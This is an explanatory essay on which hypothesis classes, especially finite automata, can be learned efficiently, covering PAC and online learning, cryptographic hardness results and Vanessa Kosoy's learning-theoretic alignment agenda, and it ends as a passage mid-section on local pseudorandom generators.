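# Which structured hypothesis classes can be learned efficiently, and why alignment theory cares

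## Hypothesis classes, examples and computing time

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a machine can learn from data, how much data it needs, and how long the computation takes. Its basic object is the hypothesis class, the set of rules in which a learner looks for the true one. A class might contain every straight line that divides a plane, every logical formula of a certain shape, or every machine with at most a hundred internal states. Every learner needs such a restriction. If a fresh coin toss decided the label of each example, past examples would carry no information about the next one, so any guarantee has to assume some regularity, and choosing a class is how we make that assumption. The setting is called realizable when the class contains the true rule, and most of the theory starts from that case.

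The subject also interests some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. These researchers, chiefly the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, want to prove theorems about how learning agents behave. For such a theorem to apply to an agent that could actually run, some feasible algorithm must be able to learn the agent's hypothesis class.

### Finite automata and their size

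Many of the relevant hypothesis classes are based on the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a simple machine that reads a string of symbols from left to right and is always in one of finitely many states. A DFA consists of an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a table giving the next state for each pair of current state and symbol, and a list of accepting states. It accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects the string otherwise. The strings it accepts make up its language. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called the regular languages, and they are exactly the ones that regular expressions can describe.

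A machine with two states, Even and Odd, starts in Even. Reading a 1 switches its state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The machine accepts a string if it ends in Odd, so it accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. On 1101, it moves to Odd, back to Even, stays in Even, and ends in Odd, so it accepts. Even this small machine can generate an intricate pattern, the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110 and which *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) uses as an example. The digit at each position, counting from zero, is 1 if the machine accepts the position written in binary and 0 otherwise. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which has two 1s, so its digit is 0.

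The description size of a hypothesis is the length of its shortest description in some fixed language. The size of a DFA is usually measured by its number of states, n. If the alphabet has k letters, its transition table has kn entries.

### What counts as learning

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked for an algorithm that uses examples to find a good approximation to an unknown rule, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps. This is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) details the version used today, which differs slightly from Valiant's.

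An unknown probability distribution D produces strings, independently of one another. An unknown rule f from the class labels each of them "yes" or "no". The learner sees m labelled strings and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh string from D. A PAC learner must achieve

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution D and every f in the class. The error parameter ε is there because ruling out every rare corner case could take exposure to nearly all possible strings. The confidence parameter δ covers bad luck, since a random sample is occasionally unrepresentative. The promise extends only to strings from the distribution that supplied the training examples. Servedio compares an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

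A PAC learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs, ignoring computing time, and its running time is the number of computational steps it takes. A class is efficiently learnable if some learner keeps both polynomial in the description size, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the strings. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* also requires the hypothesis itself to be quick to evaluate. Otherwise a learner could meet the time limit by outputting the raw data with instructions to do the hard computation later.

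A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any quickly computable rule that predicts well. Requiring a learner to be proper can make learning computationally hard, as a standard example shows. Consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each of the three parts is a conjunction of variables or their negations. Finding such a rule that fits the data is at least as hard as colouring a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Turn each vertex into a positive example, a string of 1s with a single 0 at that vertex's place, and each edge into a negative example, a string of 1s with 0s at the places of its two endpoints. Some three-part rule fits these examples if and only if three colours suffice, with each part corresponding to one colour. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so an efficient proper learner would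 give an efficient randomised algorithm for a problem that almost nobody expects to have one.

An improper learner avoids the obstacle. Multiplying out "A or B or C" turns it into a conjunction of clauses with at most three literals each, and over n variables there are at most (2n)³ such clauses. The learner starts with all of them and removes every clause that some positive example violates, which takes polynomial time. The resulting formula may not be expressible as a three-part rule, but it predicts well, which is all that PAC learning requires. For this reason, Kearns and Valiant treat a class as unresolved when the only hardness results for it concern proper learners.

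### Counting hypotheses

The number of examples that a finite class needs follows from a short calculation. Suppose a hypothesis has error greater than ε. The probability that it nevertheless agrees with m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class H has |H| members, the probability that any bad hypothesis at all survives is at most |H| times that. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for m gives

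m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, a learner can output any hypothesis in H that fits all of them and still meet the PAC condition.

There are at most n^(kn) · 2^n automata with n states, k letters and a fixed start state, because each of the kn entries in the table of moves can be any of n states, and each state is either accepting or not. (Renaming the states produces many duplicates, but an upper bound is enough.) For n = 100 and k = 2, the bound is 100^200 · 2^100. Its base-2 logarithm is about 1,430, so about 1,430 bits are enough to single out one automaton. Its natural logarithm is about 990. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, adding the confidence term of 4.6 and dividing by 0.05 gives about 19,900 examples.

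The bound rises only moderately with stricter confidence or more states. Going from 99% confidence to 99.9999% adds fewer than 200 examples, and doubling the number of states to 200 raises the requirement to roughly 45,000. *Automata Cascades* (Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo, 2022) cites a 1997 theorem by Ishigami and Tani that the sample complexity of n-state automata over k letters grows as k · n · log n when error and confidence are held fixed. The logarithm of the number of such automata grows at the same rate, so the bound based on counting them does not greatly overstate the examples needed.

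So 19,900 labelled strings contain enough information, but the obvious way to extract it takes far too long. That procedure tries every 100-state automaton until one fits, and there are about 2^1430 candidates, a number with more than 400 digits. Testing one is quick, since it only means running the automaton on 19,900 strings. But a computer that tested a billion billion automata per second would still need more than 10^400 years to get through the list. Going from 100 to 200 states somewhat more than doubles the sample, while it more than squares the number of candidates.

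A class with many candidate rules can still be easy to learn, because an algorithm may not have to check each one. Parity rules are the classic example. A parity rule labels a string of n bits according to whether the number of 1s at some unknown set of positions is odd. There are 2^n of these rules, but each labelled example gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time. Whether a large class can be learned efficiently therefore depends on whether its structure allows such a shortcut.

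### Prediction without a distribution

PAC learning assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, which poorly describes a learner whose data arrive as a stream. The online setting has no separate training phase. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) divides learning into trials. In each trial, the learner receives an example, predicts its label, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. Success is measured by the mistake bound, an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions over the whole sequence, however long it runs. The bound has to hold even if an adversary picks the examples and their order. Nobody can say when the mistakes will come, because the adversary can repeat one easy example a million times before showing anything new.

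The halving algorithm is the online version of the counting argument. It keeps a list of every hypothesis in the class that agrees with the labels so far, and predicts the label that most of them predict. When a prediction is wrong, at least half the hypotheses on the list were wrong, and the algorithm removes them. The true rule always stays on the list, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes. For the automata with 100 states and two letters, the bound is fewer than 1,430 mistakes on any sequence of examples.

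Kosoy uses a variant called the plurality algorithm to predict the next symbol of a sequence when there may be more than two possible symbols. It considers all sufficiently simple continuations of the history so far and predicts the most common first symbol among them. If the prediction is wrong, the true symbol began no more of the continuations than the predicted one did, so the mistake again removes at least half of the candidates. The learner doesn't know in advance how complex or how long the sequence will be, so it starts with low guesses for both and at least doubles a guess whenever the history exceeds it.

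Kosoy also proves a converse. If a predictor makes few mistakes on every sequence in some set, then any of those sequences can be reconstructed from a short list of the mistakes and their corrections. The number of short lists is limited, so the set can't be large. The number of simple sequences therefore determines, up to logarithmic factors, how few mistakes are possible. Like the search for a consistent automaton, the algorithm is impractical to run because, as Kosoy stresses, it may have to enumerate exponentially many sequences to make a prediction.

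Online learning is at least as hard as PAC learning. Kanade's *Mistake-Bounded Learning* shows how to convert an online learner into a PAC learner if it has mistake bound B and changes its hypothesis only after a mistake. The learner receives random examples and stops when one hypothesis has predicted (1/ε) ln(B/δ) of them correctly in a row, or after B mistakes, when the hypothesis must be correct. For the 100-state automata, at the same error and confidence as before, about 240 correct predictions in a row are enough. If the online learner is efficient and B is polynomial, the PAC learner is efficient too. A proof that no efficient PAC learner exists therefore also rules out an efficient online learner with a polynomial mistake bound.

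PAC learnability does not imply a finite mistake bound in online learning. Suppose the rule is "yes from some unknown threshold upward" on the real line. A PAC learner needs few examples, but an adversary can force mistakes forever by repeatedly asking about the middle of the interval where the threshold may still lie and declaring each prediction wrong.

### Conditional hardness

For some classes, nobody has found a faster method than trying every candidate. An unconditional proof that no efficient method exists would also prove that P differs from NP. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking whether a given automaton fits the data is quick, so if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm would find a consistent automaton whenever one exists. By the counting bound, that algorithm would be a PAC learner. Servedio points out that the same argument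 applies to any reasonable class.

Researchers instead prove conditional hardness results, which show that if a class had an efficient learner, some widely believed assumption would be false. The three-colouring argument is one such result, but it applies only to proper learners. Results that also cover improper learners usually rest on assumptions from cryptography, and Valiant already saw why. Suppose an encryption scheme stays secure even when an attacker can see the encodings of many messages of the attacker's own choosing. Then the attacker can't work out an algorithm that computes, or even approximates, the encoding function, as a successful learner would. Anyone who has the key can easily compute that function, so if such schemes exist, some easily computed functions are not efficiently learnable.

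In such cases, computing time is the only obstacle. By the counting bound, polynomially many examples are enough to learn the class of all functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute, which includes the encoding functions. The same is true of finite automata, which Worrell's *Computational Learning Theory* lists among the classes that can be learned from polynomially many samples but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, not in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant proved the hardness result for automata by showing that an efficient learner would break the RSA cryptosystem.

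A hardness result of this kind depends on its assumption. A large quantum computer would break RSA, for instance, so a result that assumes RSA is secure does not establish hardness for quantum learners. The result also concerns only the worst case. It rules out an efficient learner that succeeds for every rule in the class under every distribution, but many particular automata may still be learned quickly from many natural sources of data.

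### Efficient in terms of what

Whether an algorithm runs in time polynomial in the description size depends on how the hypotheses are described. For example, regular languages can be described by DFAs or by nondeterministic automata, in which a state may have several possible next states for the same symbol. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a string if at least one path through the states ends in an accepting one. A language that such an automaton describes with n states can require as many as 2^n states in a DFA, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of DFA states can take time exponential in the size of the nondeterministic description.

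Nondeterministic automata also require more data. One with n states and k letters has a yes-or-no entry for every letter and every pair of states, which makes 2^(kn² + n) possible machines. For 100 states and two letters, specifying a machine takes 20,100 bits, compared with 1,430 for a deterministic one, and the counting bound rises from about 19,900 examples to about 279,000. *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length* (Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the VC dimension that grows with the square of the number of states. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of strings that the class can label in every possible way. Up to constant factors, it determines how many examples a PAC learner needs, so the quadratic growth is unavoidable.

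Describing automata differently can also reduce the data needed to learn them. Ronca and colleagues build automata as cascades, which are chains of small machines that each read the input and the outputs of the machines before them. Their running example is an agent in a Minecraft-like game that must collect materials and then use a factory to build a bridge. A single DFA for such a task needs a state for every subset of the subtasks already done, so its size can double with each new subtask, while a cascade needs only one more two-state component. Ronca and colleagues prove that the sample complexity of cascades grows, up to logarithmic factors, at most in proportion to the number of components times the complexity of the most complex one. A cascade of 30 two-state components can represent a DFA with about a billion states, and if each component is simple, the data requirement scales with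 the number of components rather than the number of states. Less data is enough because very few automata with a billion states can be decomposed this way, which makes the class much smaller. The bound doesn't cover the computing time needed to find a cascade that fits the data.

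## The case that provable alignment needs efficiently learnable classes

The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's programme for building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, so that researchers can prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Its fullest statement is *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023). Much of the theory is still missing, including one of its main parts, a hypothesis class that can describe the real world and still be learned efficiently. Kosoy arrives at this requirement by asking what a proof of alignment would have to be about.

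### Proofs about agents that learn

Kosoy compares the role of proof in alignment to its role in cryptography. Nobody can prove outright that a modern cipher is secure, but cryptographers can often prove that it is secure if a certain problem is hard, and then study that problem. A theorem about an AI design would likewise reduce the question of whether the AI is aligned to whether the theorem's assumptions hold. Kosoy considers this much safer than a series of informal arguments, each of which could be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption. She doesn't think experiments are enough on their own, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results will carry over to larger systems, different algorithms or unfamiliar situations.

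In Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (2023), Kosoy says that alignment theory has to cover agents, meaning systems that learn detailed models of the world and use them to make long-term plans. She points out that an algorithm that does nothing would be safe but useless. She wants an AI that can defend people against dangerous AIs that others might build, so it must be better than people at modelling the world and planning.

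Such an agent starts out ignorant of most facts about its surroundings, so a proof about its behaviour has to establish what it can learn and how quickly. On Kosoy's definition, an agent has learned a fact once its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Regret measures how far the agent falls short. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) sets out the standard definitions. In each round t, the agent takes an action, receives an observation and suffers a loss ℓ_t, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1. An environment μ gives the probabilities of the next observation, given everything that has happened so far. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Each round counts for slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ just below 1, so the total loss is

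L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …).

The regret of a policy is its expected total loss minus the smallest expected loss that any policy could achieve in the same environment:

Reg(π, μ) = E[L | π, μ] − min over π′ of E[L | π′, μ].

A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret in every environment of the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. An agent can explore for a thousand rounds with little overall loss if γ is so close to 1 that each of the next million rounds counts nearly as much.

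Learnability in this sense concerns only data, so the policy might still take astronomically long to compute. An upper bound on regret also shows how much experience the agent needs. Kosoy wants such bounds for any plan in which an AI learns human values, because the plan fails if the AI can't gather enough information in a practical amount of time.

### Why a good average is not enough

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability, and updates these probabilities from observations. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it minimises average regret, weighted by the prior. Kosoy asks for low regret in each environment separately, which statisticians call a frequentist guarantee, mainly because people will run the AI in only one universe, and a good average over many imagined universes does not imply a good result in that one. She also sees a hint that such guarantees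 are possible in human evolution, because people can design rockets even though natural selection shaped them to gather berries and run from lions.

In the long run, low average regret and low regret in every environment often coincide. Matolcsi gives a theorem that, for countable classes in which every environment has nonzero prior probability, the average regret goes to zero exactly when the regret in each environment does. Over a limited time, the two can differ. An environment with prior probability w contributes w times its regret to the average, so its regret is at most the average divided by w. If the average is 0.001 and w is one in a million, this bound is 1,000, but regret never exceeds 1, so the agent could fail completely in that environment and hardly change the average. The two demands can also differ when some mistakes are irreversible. Some policy may still have the best average,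 but there may be no policy with low regret in every environment.

### What unlimited computing would allow

If computing time were unlimited, the class of all computer programs would be a sufficient hypothesis class for almost everything. Solomonoff induction uses this class to predict sequences. It gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. A simple form of the method takes all programs that have reproduced the sequence so far, adds up their weights for each possible next bit, and predicts the bit with the larger total.

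The method needs very little data, for the same reason as the halving algorithm. In the standard encoding, the weights add up to at most 1. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but the program that generates the sequence always keeps its weight of 2^(−L). The method therefore makes at most L mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

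AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, extends this from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Kosoy starts from AIXI because it combines learning, a preference for simple models, and planning. But no computer can run it, because some of its hypothesis programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify all of them.

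Kosoy notes that limiting the hypotheses' running time, or favouring fast programs as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does, typically produces agents that are computable but still infeasible. There are too many programs to try each one, just as there are too many 100-state automata. A faster method that works for every fast program is also unlikely to exist, because these programs include encryption functions, which no efficient learner can learn under standard assumptions.

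### What today's efficient algorithms can learn

Efficient algorithms do exist for much smaller classes. The standard example is the Markov decision process (MDP) with few states. An MDP resembles a finite automaton, except that the current state and the agent's action determine only the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives rewards. If there are few states, an agent can visit them repeatedly, estimate these probabilities, and compute a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

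Kosoy objects that the known algorithms usually require that no mistake be irreversible, that their priors usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and that the hypothesis classes are far too limited. For example, a room with 30 objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10^30 states. For an MDP with no further known structure, the data needed for learning and the time needed for planning both grow with the number of states. The agent would never see most of the room's states.

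Allowing the agent to see only part of the state makes the model more realistic but planning harder. Matolcsi cites a theorem that these partially observed processes are learnable if they have finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other, but the theorem covers only the data needed, not the computation. Kosoy points out that finding even an approximately optimal policy for such a process is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. An agent could therefore have a correct model that is easy to simulate and still be unable to work out what to do.

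Kosoy concludes that a realistic agent has to exploit structure in its environment, such as separate parts or processes that unfold on different timescales. She wants a compositional language that describes this structure by building complex hypotheses out of simpler ones. The description of the room could then grow with the number of objects instead of the number of their combinations, much as the description of a cascade grows with the number of its components.

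### The four properties

Kosoy calls the missing object a frugal universal prior. The hypotheses to which it gives positive probability form the agent's hypothesis class. She asks for four properties:

1. The prior assigns higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. The class is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find an approximately optimal policy in feasible time, for instance in time polynomial in the length of the history and the description size of the hypothesis.
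4. If the environment contains no irreversible mistakes, a feasible learning algorithm achieves a good regret bound.

Kosoy thinks the fourth property is probably strictly stronger than the third. AIXI's prior has the first two properties but not the other two. Priors over small MDPs can have the last two, but small MDPs are not a rich class. As with nondeterministic automata and cascades, polynomial time in the description size is a much stricter standard than polynomial time in the number of states.

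Since a class with the fourth property almost certainly can't contain every fast program, the agenda depends on a bet that the regularities of the real world fit into some narrower class. One of Kosoy's candidate languages, compositional polytope-MDPs, combines processes that don't interact and processes on different timescales. It has the third property, but its regret bounds still had to be worked out in 2023. Another candidate is string machines, which build automata from diagrams.

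### Moving the doubt to the assumptions

A valid proof of alignment would not show that its assumptions are true. Kosoy accepts this, and compares it to a provably secure protocol that fails because a user chose a birthday as the password. She thinks checking the assumptions may take knowledge of physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. A proof is still worth having if its assumptions are easier to check than the claim that the AI is aligned.

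This defence works poorly for the realizability assumption, because that assumption is almost certainly false. The real environment contains the agent itself and other agents that may be just as complex, and the agent can't hold an exact model of it all. Adding every conceivable environment to the class doesn't help either. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learner can succeed if it treats all environments as possible.

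Matolcsi shows how badly a guarantee can fail outside the class. In the example, one of two actions is always worse than the other, and the agent's class contains only bandits, environments in which the probabilities of each observation depend only on the current action. The policy plays the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. If each observation is a fair coin toss, the policy plays the bad action twice on average, and that average is below three for every bandit. Its regret therefore goes to zero in every environment in the class. But in an environment outside the class where the observations always alternate, the policy never switches to the good action.

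Enlarging the class only shifts the problem to other sequences. Partially observed processes with finitely many states can produce the alternating sequence, but they can't reliably produce a sequence that marks the numbers not divisible by any square above 1, and a policy can have the same flaw for that sequence. Matolcsi concedes that the examples are contrived and that ordinary training might never produce such a policy. They are still a serious problem for the agenda, because the agenda's goal is a proof that the policy will behave well. Requiring Bayes-optimality doesn't solve the problem in general, because with some priors, an agent can keep falling for false promises of reward spelled out in its observations.

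Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. A hypothesis in this framework can be a set of probability distributions. For example, it might specify that every even-numbered bit is 0 and leave the odd-numbered bits open. The agent judges a policy by its worst result within the set. If the class is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of these partial hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least about as much as the hypothesis guarantees. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy said that replacing the worst case with any average over the set leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees cover only environments that match something in the prior.

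Matolcsi, who also wrote *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, called the guarantees proved by early 2023 "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brings the problem closer to a solution. He also doubts that real systems will resemble infra-Bayesian agents closely enough for us to learn much about them from the theory. Kosoy expects the ideal case to be informative about systems that only approximate it. She and Appel have since extended the theory of regret bounds to a broad range of decision problems with such partial hypotheses, which partly answers the complaint about weak guarantees. The computing time such agents need is a separate problem.

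Non-realizability may also be less damaging than the worst cases suggest. Vinayak Pathak agrees that a learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but asks when learning requires an exact simulation. Improper learners can predict well without finding the true rule in its original form. A preference for simplicity can also help. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the bits that follow a computable rule, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. Kosoy would like to extend this result to agents and to priors with bounded resources, which is one reason to want the first of her four properties.

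### Whether deep learning has already found the class

A more practical objection is that engineers don't seem to need a named hypothesis class. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the general point against another mathematical programme, the Alignment Research Center's, by arguing that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often guided by crude tricks and intuition. Neural networks learn a great deal about the world, although nobody can say exactly which class of models they are learning.

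Kosoy accepts much of this. In the interview with Petillo, she says that in some situations neural networks provably can't learn other neural networks efficiently, yet they often succeed on real problems. She infers that the world has some property that makes it learnable, or that the networks learn some underlying class that captures many real phenomena. Mathematicians have described this class only in very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers. Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn the frugal universal prior.

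If so, the success of deep learning is the best evidence that the class exists, and it supports Kosoy's bet about the structure of the world. It doesn't provide a theorem, because a guarantee has to state the environments for which it holds. Without a description of the class, nobody can derive how a network will behave far from its training data, where she expects a powerful AI to operate. She argues that learning from human data helps, but that it is very unclear whether a system would stay aligned as it moved from imitating people to planning better than they do.

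This reply shows that someone should identify the class, but not that inventing a new language is the best way to do it. Researchers could instead study the networks directly, as the UK AI Security Institute does in *Learning Theory*, a research agenda on how training dynamics and the built-in preferences of learning algorithms shape what models do in new situations. Kosoy considers such work relevant, but gives it lower priority because it already gets a lot of academic attention and because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before it is safe. The risk in her own approach is that her language may describe a different class from the one that networks learn. Theorems about it then wouldn't apply to the AI systems people use, unless developers adopted her algorithms. Her plan allows for anything from a formally verified algorithm to one that follows the theory loosely, but the looser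 version would again rely on some of the informal argument that the proof was supposed to replace.

Time is the other practical concern. Kosoy told Petillo in December 2023 that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably several decades away. She also argued that regulation can only provide more time, and that the best use of it is to develop the theory. Reviewers of her overview on the forum LessWrong disagree about how to use that time. One considers the agenda underrated and suggests that future automated alignment researchers should work on the problems it identifies. Another thinks programmes that rely on automating the research are more promising than safety theory built around AIXI.

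### The programme in 2026

The agenda has few researchers and uncertain funding. Kosoy began it in her spare time, then received support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, and later from the Long-Term Future Fund. MIRI has since shifted towards outreach and policy because it expects dangerous AI to arrive before the theory is ready. The *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project* collects donations for researchers in this area. Kosoy and Appel, a two-person team, asked on the funding site Manifund for enough money to hire and train one more researcher for about a year. In *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* (2025), Kosoy proposed her own training programme, but she later had to cancel it for lack of funding. In 2026 she is instead mentoring in the PIBBSS fellowship, a research programme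 for newcomers to the field. Several of her former students have contributed results, and she has said that the main bottleneck is a shortage of competent researchers rather than of open problems.

In a later review of her 2023 overview, Kosoy described the search for a frugal compositional language as "still very much open". *Stringological sequence prediction I* followed in April 2026 with her first efficient algorithms for part of the problem. They predict highly repetitive sequences. When she published them, she called the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of the agenda. Until then, by her account, every mathematical model in the agenda had been either a simple toy or computationally infeasible. The algorithms work only for sequences without randomness, and they don't choose actions.

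## Learning finite automata from random examples

Finite automata are a natural first test for any plan that needs learnable hypothesis classes. Learning them takes only a modest amount of data, but learning the whole class in polynomial time is almost certainly impossible. The earliest results show only that finding a small automaton that fits the data is hard, while later results show that predicting the labels by any method is hard, even when the strings are uniformly random.

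### Finding a small automaton that fits

Finding the smallest automaton that agrees with every labelled string, the obvious strategy, is NP-hard, as E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin both proved in 1978. Their result also rules out efficient PAC learners that must output an automaton no larger than necessary. Given a sample of m different strings, we could run such a learner on examples drawn uniformly from the sample and require an error below 1/m. Each string has probability 1/m, so the learner's automaton would have to be right on all of them, which would solve the NP-hard problem.

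A learner could still succeed with an automaton somewhat larger than the smallest one consistent with the examples. But Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed that if the smallest has k states, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent one with at most k^α states, for any fixed α (even 10), unless P equals NP. As Kearns and Valiant point out, this result doesn't rule out a learner whose automaton also grows with the required accuracy, and so with the amount of data.

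You can always build an automaton that fits the sample by giving every prefix of every string its own state. But this only memorises the sample, takes roughly one state per bit of data, and gives no basis for classifying new strings. A useful learning algorithm must find an automaton much smaller than this one when a small one exists.

Let B be the total number of bits in the sample. An automaton that memorises the sample has at most about B times as many states as the smallest consistent automaton. An early result ruled out efficient algorithms that come within a factor below 9/8 of the smallest size, and Pitt and Warmuth raised that factor to B^(1/14 − c), for any constant c > 0. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, raised it to B^(1 − c), which nearly matches memorising. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish samples consistent with some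 automaton of B^c states from samples for which every consistent automaton needs at least B^(1 − c) states. With a trillion bits and c = 1/4, these sizes are a thousand states and a billion states.

The larger factor matters because Raymond Board and Pitt had already shown that an efficient proper learner for automata could be used to compress data. Whenever a small automaton fits the sample, the learner would yield one substantially smaller than the sample. Chalermsook and colleagues rule out such compression, so no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn automata by outputting automata of any size, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Pitt and Warmuth had asked for a proof of this 25 years earlier.

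*Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that the search is NP-complete even when the data are very orderly, with every example a prefix of the same string.

### From a cipher to an automaton

The proofs above do not rule out an improper learner, which may predict with something other than an automaton. They show that it is hard to distinguish samples that a small automaton fits from samples that none fits. But Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz explain in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2014) that an improper learner might find some other rule that fits in both cases. They also cite a result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that many standard ways of deriving the hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness must fail, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory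 is false.

Kearns and Valiant therefore started from public-key cryptography. In a public-key cipher, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages, which anybody can use, and keeps a secret that allows her to decrypt them. In RSA, she picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N and an exponent e. Bob encrypts a number x as

y = x^e mod N,

the remainder when N divides x^e. Alice recovers x as y^d mod N, where the secret exponent d satisfies de = 1 mod (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, for example, N is 33 and d is 7. Bob encrypts 4 as 31, because 4³ = 64 leaves remainder 31, and 31^7 leaves remainder 4 again.

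An eavesdropper, Eve, doesn't know d, but she can encrypt any message x herself and label the result y with the last bit of x. This gives her as many examples as she wants of the rule "the last bit of the decryption of y". If an efficient algorithm could learn that rule, Eve could train it on her own examples and apply its predictor to the encrypted messages that Bob sends.

The last bit is enough to recover the whole message. If Eve multiplies y by 2^e, she gets the encryption of 2x mod N. Since N is odd, the last bit of 2x mod N is 0 if x is less than N/2 and 1 if x is greater. Each further doubling halves the remaining range, so after about log₂ N rounds only one candidate is left. This search needs a predictor that is always right. But Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that one slightly better than a coin toss is also enough to recover the message, so learning the rule even weakly is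 as hard as breaking RSA.

The remaining step is to show that a small automaton can compute this rule. Raising y to the power d takes a long chain of squarings, each depending on the one before. Kearns and Valiant avoid the chain by putting its results into the input. Instead of y alone, each example contains the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N. Anyone can compute this list from y and N, so it gives Eve no new information. Decryption then only requires multiplying the entries that match the 1s in the binary form of d, modulo N. In the small example, the list is 31, 4, 16, and d = 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, so all three entries are multiplied. Their product is 1,984, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by N. Earlier work on circuits had shown that a Boolean formula of polynomial size, built from "and", "or" and "not", can carry out such a multiplication.

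A formula can use its inputs in any order, while an automaton reads them once from left to right. Repeating the input enough times lets the automaton evaluate the formula anyway. For example, suppose the formula is "(x₃ or x₁) and x₂" and the input is 110, written three times in a row. The automaton first reads up to x₃. Since x₃ is 0, it must check x₁, which it finds in the second copy. Since x₁ is 1, the bracket is true, and only x₂ is left to check. x₂ is also 1, so the automaton accepts. Its state only needs to record which part of the formula it is checking and how far it has read in the current copy. If variables occur s times in the formula and the input has n bits, about s · n states are enough. The automaton checks each occurrence at most once, so s copies of the input are enough.

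Eve can repeat her examples as often as necessary, so an efficient learner for polynomial-size automata would give her a predictor for the last bit, which she could use to read Bob's messages. The predictor could take any form, such as an automaton or a neural network. Kearns and Valiant give a similar argument for another cipher. Breaking it is exactly as hard as factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

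### Uniformly random strings

The strings in this proof are lists of powers modulo N, repeated many times, and few natural sources of data would produce them. In 1989, Pitt asked whether automata become learnable if the examples come from the uniform distribution or "some other known simple distribution" (as quoted in *Learning DFA from Simple Examples*). The uniform case stayed open until 2021, when Daniely and Vardi showed in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* that automata are not learnable from uniformly distributed examples, provided that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

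A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. In a local generator, each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, where k stays fixed as the seed grows. For each output bit, the generator publicly picks k seed positions at random and applies a fixed rule P to the bits there. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s > 1 there are some k and P for which n seed bits yield n^s output bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. This means that the algorithm's probability of answering "generator" differs by at most 1/3 between generator output and coin tosses. With s = 2, a thousand seed bits give a million output bits.

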